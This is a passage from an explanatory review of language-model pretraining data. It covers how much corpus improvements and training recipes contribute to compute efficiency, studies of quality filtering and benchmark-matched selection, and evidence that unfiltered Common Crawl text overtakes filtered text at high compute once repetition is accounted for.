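If a newer recipe adds 2 points on average and a newer corpus adds 6, the formula predicts a gain of 8 points from using both. The formula explained 88 per cent of the variance in the scores. Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, so a developer doesn't need a particular recipe to benefit from better text.

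Their compute multiples fit this conclusion less well. If the gains of 12.0 from data and 3.7 from the recipe were independent, they would multiply to about 44. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and corpus directly with the 2025 pair, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. If both separate multiples start from the 2019 pair, data's share depends on which change comes first. Improving the data first gives a gain of 12 times and leaves only 1.25 for the recipe, while improving the recipe first gives 3.7 times and leaves 4 for the data. Data could therefore account for about half to nine-tenths of the doublings.

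Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among changes in model design. They undid four improvements made to the standard design since 2017. Multiplying their separate effects predicted a compute multiple of 3.55, but undoing all four together gave only 1.33.

### From OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb

OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked in Reddit posts with enough upvotes. The upvotes acted as a kind of human quality filter, so the multiple of 12 is not a gain over raw web text. Later corpora draw on far more of the web and choose pages by their measured effect on models.

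Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, used a fastText classifier, the simple type that DCLM uses, to select about 1 trillion English tokens from FineWeb's 15 trillion. To choose its positive examples by experiment instead of judgement, they tested each candidate collection with a short run of continued pretraining. They took a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and trained it on another 10 billion, with 30 per cent from the collection and the rest from the usual mix, alongside a control that got only the usual mix. Each test took about 110 GPU hours, against 1,200 for training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The collections that passed included web pages that a language model had graded highly, DCLM's instructions and Reddit explanations, textbooks, synthetic educational text, and pages from specially chosen sites. Random pages from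 several raw web collections served as negative examples. The classifier trained on 600,000 examples, half of them positive, and kept every page it gave a probability above 0.5. A second round, which added examples labelled by the first classifier, improved the results slightly, but a third did not.

Models with 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 42.3 per cent on nine English tests with plain FineWeb, 44.6 with FineWeb-Edu and 45.9 with Ultra-FineWeb. Ultra-FineWeb avoids most of FineWeb-Edu's losses on common-sense tests. It scored 36.5 per cent on CommonsenseQA, against 34.3 for plain FineWeb and 31.5 for FineWeb-Edu, and almost matched plain FineWeb on HellaSwag. Still, two-thirds of its total gain over plain FineWeb comes from ARC, where scores rose by 11.4 points on the easier part and 10.5 on the harder part.

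### Tests that resemble the filter

Wang and colleagues used nine of the ten tests in OLMES, leaving out only BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They kept the version of their classifier with the highest average on those nine tests, so Patel and Han measured the 2025 corpus on nearly the same tests that had been used in developing it. OpenWebText's pages were chosen using Reddit votes, without any such tests.

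The Pile came out after OpenWebText and adds research papers, code, legal opinions and patents, yet it did much worse in the experiment. Patel and Han suggest that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They expect tests of coding or problem solving would have given very different multiples.

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), an Apple team measured how much it helps to pretrain on web pages that resemble benchmark questions. The team compared 10 million pages with practice questions from ten benchmarks, ranked each page by its similarity to the closest question, and trained a fastText classifier to recognise the top tenth. After removing pages that overlapped with the test questions, it trained over 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. Models trained on DCLM's filtered data needed 2.1 times as much compute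 to match those trained on the selected text, and models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much.

A multiple of 2.1 is 1.1 doublings, more than half of what Patel and Han attribute to six years of model design. The Apple team achieved it only by selecting text that resembled the tests more closely than the text a good general filter selects. But when the team selected pages that resembled 39 other benchmarks, its models still did at least as well on the original ten as models trained on DCLM's data. Text chosen to resemble many kinds of question seems to help models answer other kinds too, though all of these are still benchmark questions.

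### Small runs

The experiment's largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOPs, is small. At a common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, it is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. FineWeb's main runs used about 360 times as much compute, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B used about 70,000 times as much.

This could bias the result in either direction. A run of 5.8 billion tokens does not repeat any of OpenWebText's 9 billion, so the later corpora gain no advantage from their larger size, as they would in a long run. On the other hand, Patel and Han expect quality filtering to matter less for large models, which can learn from poor text without losing much else. The ranking of two corpora can also change with the length of training. Wang and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu beat plain FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens, but that plain FineWeb was ahead on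 HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA after 380 billion.

Much of the value of model design also doesn't show up in small runs. Patel and Han think that its main contribution was to make larger runs possible. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and many inventions of these years dealt with such problems. A design that saves no compute in a small run may allow a run a thousand times larger to finish.

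In 2020, for example, OpenAI researchers advised putting most extra compute into larger models rather than more tokens. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that the number of tokens should grow about as fast as the number of parameters. According to a formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, switching to the 2022 rule gives no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOPs but is equivalent to 3.7 times the compute at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Patel and Han's method would have missed this gain at any scale, because they gave every recipe its best balance of parameters and tokens, including recipes that predate the 2022 finding.

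The starting year matters too, because GPT-2 was already a transformer, the design that nearly all language models have used since. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017, and estimate that switching to transformers was equivalent to using 352 times the compute at 2023 budgets. They extrapolated this from runs with less than a thousandth of that compute, and the result depends on the gap between two fitted exponents, which describe how fast each design improves with compute. Changing that gap by a quarter moves their estimate of total progress from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Even so, in any comparison that starts before the transformer, model design would probably contribute much more than data.

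Patel and Han caution that their results depend heavily on the learning rate, which they could tune only at a few points. For OLMo 2 they used settings that its developers had published for small models, an advantage most of the older recipes lacked. They consider the real uncertainty in the recipe multiples larger than their error bars. The GPT-NeoX recipe, for instance, did better than the older GPT-2 recipe at the smaller compute budgets and worse at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which may be noise. Other choices of recipe or corpus for each year would also have changed the multiples. They also did not test synthetic text or text written by paid experts, and most of their corpora are selections from Common Crawl, which developers cannot keep filtering indefinitely.

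### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

Estimates of "algorithmic progress" usually count everything that lets a model reach the same level with less compute, including better data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023:

loss = *A* / (*N* × e^(*at*))^*α* + *B* / (*D* × e^(*bt*))^*β*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *t* the year. The rates *a* and *b* measure how fast parameters and tokens become more effective. The other symbols are constants. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

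A high value of *b* means newer models learn more from each token, which could be because the text is better or because the models use it better. Ho and colleagues say their method cannot separate these two causes. They measured loss on Wikipedia articles and an old collection of annotated text, mostly newspaper articles. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised scores on ARC and MMLU but left perplexity on Wikipedia almost unchanged, so their estimate would include almost none of that filter's benefit.

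Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, collects later estimates of how much less compute is needed each year for the same capability, which range from 1.1 to 300 times less. Its author guesses about 10 times, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. At that rate, models would have become a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs differ too little to explain such a gain. He thinks better data contributes, as do design changes that help more at larger scale, but that neither clearly accounts for the whole gain. The estimates do not separate the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of compute, by measuring it only among models with the same training recipe. Its measure of "algorithmic quality" includes whatever else raises capability at a given compute, so it also combines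 data and design.

Patel and Han's joint gain of 1.57 times a year is much slower than the 3 times a year usually quoted from Ho and colleagues. Over six years, the first rate compounds to a gain of about 15 times and the second to about 730 times. Patel and Han attribute much of the gap to improvements that appear only in larger runs. They also used the same tokenizer throughout, which excluded any gain from better tokenizers.

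Gundlach and colleagues did the reverse of Patel and Han, testing many changes in model design and none in data. For data they rely on the DCLM study, which claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for its own corpus but found most older web corpora within a factor of three of each other. Their reconstructed estimate of progress from 2012 to 2023 is smaller than Ho and colleagues' by a factor of 6.5, and they list better data as one possible reason for the gap.

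Data's share of all progress also depends on how much compute grew. Ho and colleagues combine a millionfold increase in compute since 2014 with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, so compute accounts for 58 per cent of the doublings. If data supplied two-thirds of the remaining 42 per cent, as Patel and Han's multiples suggest, it would account for 28 per cent of the total. This calculation is rough, because the two studies cover different years and measure different things. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 models released from 2022 to 2025 and attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance differences among the leading ones to training compute. Among less advanced models, they found that developers' own techniques and shared advances mattered much more.

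These estimates also stop before pretraining loss began to fall faster at OpenAI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine the loss of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. The fixed sample makes the models comparable, but better data, better design and more compute would all lower the loss, so the trend alone cannot show how much each contributed.

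## Unfiltered web text at high compute

Patel and Han expected quality filtering to matter less for large models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the extreme case of no filtering and found that a large enough model, trained for long enough, predicts text best when its training data is raw Common Crawl. The title refers to Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that simple methods that scale with compute eventually beat human-designed ones.

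*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) gave an earlier hint of this, finding that aggressive filtering of Common Crawl could lower a GPT-like model's scores on a wide range of tasks. Gao suspected that a filter measures only a proxy for quality, so filtering too aggressively harms quality itself.

### The best loss a data set can give

Most experiments on pretraining data fix the compute budget and compare the results. Mohri and colleagues ignore cost and judge a data set *D* by the best loss that any model can reach on it:

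best loss(*D*) = minimum of loss(*D*, *M*, *N*) over all *M* and *N*,

where *M* is the number of parameters and *N* the number of training tokens, counting repeats. A model can pass through its text as often as helps.

They could not train on all 240 trillion tokens of the DCLM pool, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They applied each filter to the same sample, which keeps the ratio of filtered to raw data the same as at full scale. Most of the comparisons use the smallest sample. The table shows how much of that sample each filter keeps, and how many passes an 11-billion-token run makes through what remains.

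| Filter | Tokens kept | Tokens left | Passes in 11 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent | 670 million | 16 |
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4 per cent | 338 million | 33 |
| Little repetition | 45.3 per cent | 304 million | 36 |
| English classifier | 28.2 per cent | 189 million | 58 |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13 per cent | 87 million | 126 |
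| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplication and DCLM's classifier) | 2.1 per cent | 14 million | 780 |

The models follow Llama's design and have 15 million, 80 million, 330 million, 1 billion or 7 billion parameters. Each result comes from a separate training run with its own learning-rate schedule. The main measure is the average loss on three English datasets: C4, FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, which a language model wrote.

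### Where raw text overtakes filtered text

The 15-million-parameter model did worse when trained on the raw pool than on data from any of the four looser filters. Its loss on the raw pool was still falling after 100 billion tokens, but it seemed unlikely to catch up. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw pool eventually beat all five filtered sets, and did so earlier for larger models. The 1-billion-parameter model reached the best loss, 3.37, on the raw pool.

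The DCLM-Baseline set had only 14 million tokens, far too few for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens, an amount that would normally have to be filtered from a raw pool of almost 5 billion. Training on the 670-million-token raw pool still gave better results once the model was large enough and had trained for long enough. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one extremely small data set, though 100 million tokens is still very little text.

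They then varied the size of the pool, comparing only raw text and text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules. For the 1-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook filtered text after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three passes through a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten passes through a pool of 10 billion. The training needed rose from about 0.7 billion tokens to 6 billion and then 100 billion, so a pool 15 times larger required roughly 150 times as much training. For the 80-million-parameter model, raw text overtook filtered text on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

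The crossover therefore depends on how much compute is available relative to the amount of text. A developer with modest compute and plenty of web pages should still filter, because the raw pool was the worst choice at the smallest compute budgets in the same experiments.

### Adding junk on purpose

The raw pool might have won because filters throw away good pages along with the bad. To see whether poor text itself does harm, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool:

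- **Random strings.** They invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents.
- **Shuffled pages.** They took other Common Crawl pages and put the words of each in random order. The largest set had eight times as much shuffled text as real text.

Adding junk, whether shuffled pages or random strings, hurt the 15-million-parameter model, but the gap with the plain pool closed as models grew. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion training tokens, every mixture with shuffled pages beat the plain pool except the one with eight times as much junk, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. Mixtures with random strings roughly matched the plain pool, and a small dose of random strings helped.

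Shuffled pages can still teach a model something because they keep their words. A scrambled copy of "The capital of France is Paris" still puts "France" and "Paris" together. Another possible reason for the gain is that shuffled text reduces memorisation. With twice as much shuffled text as real text, a run of 11 billion tokens goes through the real pages about 5 times instead of 16. Mohri and colleagues leave both explanations open, but note that synthetic text may work better than junk if junk helps mainly by preventing memorisation.

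Shuffled pages also hurt performance slightly. The 330-million-parameter model lost its advantage when the team measured loss only on the first token of a document, where a model cannot yet distinguish a real page from a scrambled one.

### Spare capacity and wrong facts

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle bad text in parts of the network that do not interfere with the parts that handle good text, while a small model has no room to separate them. They prove a version of this for a very simple linear model that learns several tasks with unrelated inputs. If the tasks' outputs are also unrelated, each task needs one unit of capacity, and the result can be written as

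lowest error = noise + *e*ᵣ₊₁ + *e*ᵣ₊₂ + … + *e*ₖ.

Here *r* is the model's capacity, *k* is the number of tasks, and the *e*s are the errors from ignoring each task, sorted from largest to smallest. Suppose two useful tasks have errors of 9 and 4 and a junk task has an error of 6. A model with room for two tasks learns the first useful task and the junk task, but not the second useful task. It would learn both useful tasks if the junk were filtered out or if it had room for a third task.

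The proof assumes unlimited data, so it shows why junk need not hurt a large model, but not why junk would help.

Extra capacity does not protect a model from false statements that look like true ones. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. For this case, Mohri and colleagues derive how much a filter can lower the loss on a question with one right answer:

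reduction in loss = −ln(*q* + (1 − *q*) × *w* / *c*).

*q* is the share of relevant text that gives the right answer, *c* is the share of right text that the filter keeps, and *w* is the share of wrong text that it keeps. A filter that keeps half of the right text and a tenth of the wrong text (*c* = 0.5, *w* = 0.1) lowers the loss by 0.51 if half of the relevant text is right (*q* = 0.5), but by only 0.07 if 92 per cent is right (*q* = 0.92). A filter that removes a larger share of the right text than of the wrong text raises the loss.

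To estimate *q*, they searched Common Crawl for documents relevant to MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT-5-mini judge them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it, which gives a *q* of about 92 per cent. In the other three subjects it was 94 per cent or more. Even a perfect filter would help little at these levels. However, the check is small and they chose subjects with rare keywords, so it gives little evidence about topics where false claims are common.

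### What a repeated page is worth

Filtered text runs out sooner, so the case for raw text depends on how quickly repeated text loses its value. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out. One with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens and ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than a model trained once on 178 billion fresh tokens. They summarise their results in a formula for how much fresh text a repeated data set is worth:

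fresh-text equivalent = *U* × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))),

where *U* is the number of distinct tokens and *R* the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes are worth about 3.7 fresh ones, 16 passes about 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that repetition can do active harm, which this formula cannot describe. About a quarter of their repeated runs, where they could make the comparison, ended with a worse loss than a single pass through the same text. Their models had 23 million to 361 million parameters and trained on web text for up to 16 passes. The second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after

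2.7 × *t*^0.24 passes,

where *t* is the number of training tokens per parameter. That is about 5 or 6 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 or 11 at 300.

They also measured how much worse a repeated run is than one of the same length on fresh text. The cost rises almost in proportion to

*z* = (number of passes − 1) × parameters / distinct tokens.

This helps to explain the crossover. When the model and the length of a long run are fixed, the number of passes over the data is inversely proportional to the number of distinct tokens, so *z* rises with the inverse square of the share of text that a filter keeps. A filter that keeps 13 per cent of the text multiplies *z* by about 59, and one that keeps 2.1 per cent multiplies it by about 2,300. A larger model also raises *z*. In separate runs on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with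 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

Repeating training data becomes harmful sooner for code than for web text. When Chai and Xiong gave each model 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, 12 passes through the data produced better results than one for web text but worse results for GitHub code. A developer who adds a small code collection to the training mix can therefore repeat it fewer times than web text.

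Better training methods can reduce the harm from repeating training text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines random masking, a technique from diffusion language models, with strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero at each step and discourages memorisation. It estimates that the masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. Such methods would probably help small filtered sets most, and so raise the compute level at which unfiltered text gives better results.

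### Repeating good pages or loosening the filter

A developer who runs short of filtered text can repeat it or loosen the filter to include more pages. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) tested repetition with a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens. The table gives the model's score on CORE, DCLM's average of 22 tests, for different numbers of passes through DCLM-Baseline text.

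| Passes | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With weight decay raised, ten passes through the filtered text beat one pass through RefinedWeb text, a set ten times larger that includes it.

This result is compatible with the crossover because the two studies set the length of training differently. Fang and colleagues fixed the compute and gave the larger set a single pass, while Mohri and colleagues trained on every set for as long as it helped. Fang and colleagues expected their result to reverse when text is much scarcer than compute, so that a few passes through RefinedWeb would beat many passes through DCLM-Baseline.

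Another experiment repeated individual pages according to quality. It used training sets of 138 billion tokens, built from a version of DCLM-Baseline that had been cut to 280 billion tokens with its duplicates kept. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2 on CORE when the best pages appeared up to five times and weaker ones less often, and 40.4 when the set used as many different pages as possible. The gap is small, but the approach avoids having to either keep or discard each page.

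The case for loosening the filter comes first from models that match images to captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) started with 128 million image-caption pairs from the web and applied a popular filter that keeps 10 per cent of them. When models trained on 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million samples, when models trained on the filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, unfiltered data gave higher accuracy.

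To explain this, Goyal and colleagues model the error after *n* samples as *a* × *n*^*b* + *d*, where a more negative *b* means more useful data. They estimate *b* at −0.18 for the best tenth of the pairs and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. Doubling the number of samples cuts the reducible part of the error by about 12 per cent with the best pairs and 7 per cent with the weaker ones. But *b* moves closer to zero each time the model repeats the same pairs, and after about four passes the best pairs were less useful than weaker pairs the model had not yet seen. The share of pairs that gave the best results on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, rose from 10 per cent below 100 million samples to 20 per cent up to 350 million and 30 per cent beyond that.

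Loosening may help language models even before any text repeats. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the Apple study that selected pages resembling benchmark questions, also varied the share of Nemotron-CC it kept. Keeping the top 3 per cent worked best at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 10 per cent at around 10²² and 30 per cent beyond 10²³. The fitted rule is

best share in per cent = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × FLOPs^0.25.

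The evidence for this trend is mixed. Nait Saada and colleagues, also at Apple, found no clear trend in their own filtering experiments once they allowed for noise. They attribute the difference to extrapolation in the other study.

### Extrapolating to all of Common Crawl

Mohri and colleagues used their crossover points to estimate the compute at which raw text would win on the full 240-trillion-token pool. Their data show how many training tokens a model of a given size needs before raw text beats the best result on RefinedWeb text. To convert this to compute, they had to assume how long a developer would train a model of each size, and they tried both 600 tokens per parameter, as in DeepSeek V4, and four passes through the pool. With either assumption, crossover compute and pool size fall almost exactly on a straight line on logarithmic scales, and the line reaches 240 trillion tokens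 at about 10³⁰ FLOPs.

The estimate is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOPs for 2030.

The standard formula shows what such a run would look like. With 600 tokens per parameter,

6 × *M* × 600*M* = 10³⁰, so *M* = √(10³⁰ / 3,600) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³.

That is a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on 10,000 trillion tokens, or about 42 passes through the pool. By the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, 42 passes are equivalent to training once on new text about 15 times the pool's size. With four passes, the same compute would train a model with 174 trillion parameters, about ten times as many, on only 5.5 tokens per parameter, far below the usual 20. A developer would be unlikely to choose either run.

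The extrapolation is also very long. The largest training pool had 10 billion tokens, 24,000 times fewer than the full pool. The 1-billion-parameter model used about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach its crossover on that pool, less than a billionth of the predicted figure. The line is fitted to at most five points, one per model size, so even a nearly perfect fit does not show that it stays straight. Some of those points also seem to lie beyond the measurements. At 600 tokens per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model would train on 600 billion tokens, six times as many as at its crossover on the largest pool.

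If the Apple formula for the best share of data to keep held at any scale, a developer should stop filtering at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which the largest runs already exceed. The formula starts from Nemotron-CC, which has no near-duplicates and includes rewritten pages, so using it unfiltered is a milder step than using raw web text. The Apple team also warns that the curve may bend as the share approaches 100 per cent. Still, this estimate differs from the earlier one by a factor of about 25,000, so the two are a poor guide to when filtering will stop helping.

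Duplicate pages add to the uncertainty. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33 per cent of a small version of DCLM-Baseline and 83 per cent of a version built from 20 times as much of the crawl. A small random sample contains few duplicates, but the full pool holds much less distinct text than its token count suggests. Mohri and colleagues do not expect duplication to change their general conclusion, but it could move the crossover.

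### Loss, MMLU and mathematics

The crossover was found mainly in loss, which can disagree with test scores, as it did for FineWeb-Edu. The raw pool also had lower loss on FineWeb-Edu text alone, so its advantage is not limited to predicting messy web pages. The pattern was roughly the same on three easy tests, ARC-Easy, PIQA and SocialIQA (questions about social situations), although those scores were much noisier. But Mohri and colleagues did not test MMLU, where filters have made the most difference.

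Larger runs suggest that the benefit on MMLU lasts longer. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports results for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 6 × 10²² FLOPs. The models scored 54.6 per cent on MMLU with RefinedWeb's rules alone and 63.1 per cent with DCLM's classifier. The classifier also raised scores on the harder part of ARC by 3.0 points and lowered those on HellaSwag and PIQA by less than half a point each. MMLU accounts for more than half of the gain in the ten-test average. In the repetition experiments by Fang and colleagues, DCLM-Baseline's lead over RefinedWeb was also larger on MMLU than on CORE. A developer who cares about MMLU may therefore want to keep the filter well past the point at which loss alone would favour raw text.

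The models in the crossover study were also weak. A loss of 3.37 means that they typically assigned the correct next token a probability of 3.4 per cent. Even the largest runs took no more than two or three days on one machine with eight GPUs. Mohri and colleagues tested only dense models, with no synthetic text, no change of mix during training and no fine-tuning. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models may be more sensitive to poor text, and that synthetic text could delay the crossover by increasing the supply of good text. Their pool also predates 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text, and they do not know whether the larger amounts in newer crawls would do harm.

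Patel and Han's 12-fold data gain came from short runs, and filtered text also did better in the short runs here, so the crossover does not contradict their result.

The study has even less bearing on mathematics-rich mixes. Mathematics is so rare in Common Crawl that the smallest pool contained at most about 3 million tokens of it, and none of the tests required a worked solution. A developer who keeps the whole web can still add mathematics, code or reasoning traces to it, and Mohri and colleagues did not compare the raw pool with such a mixture.
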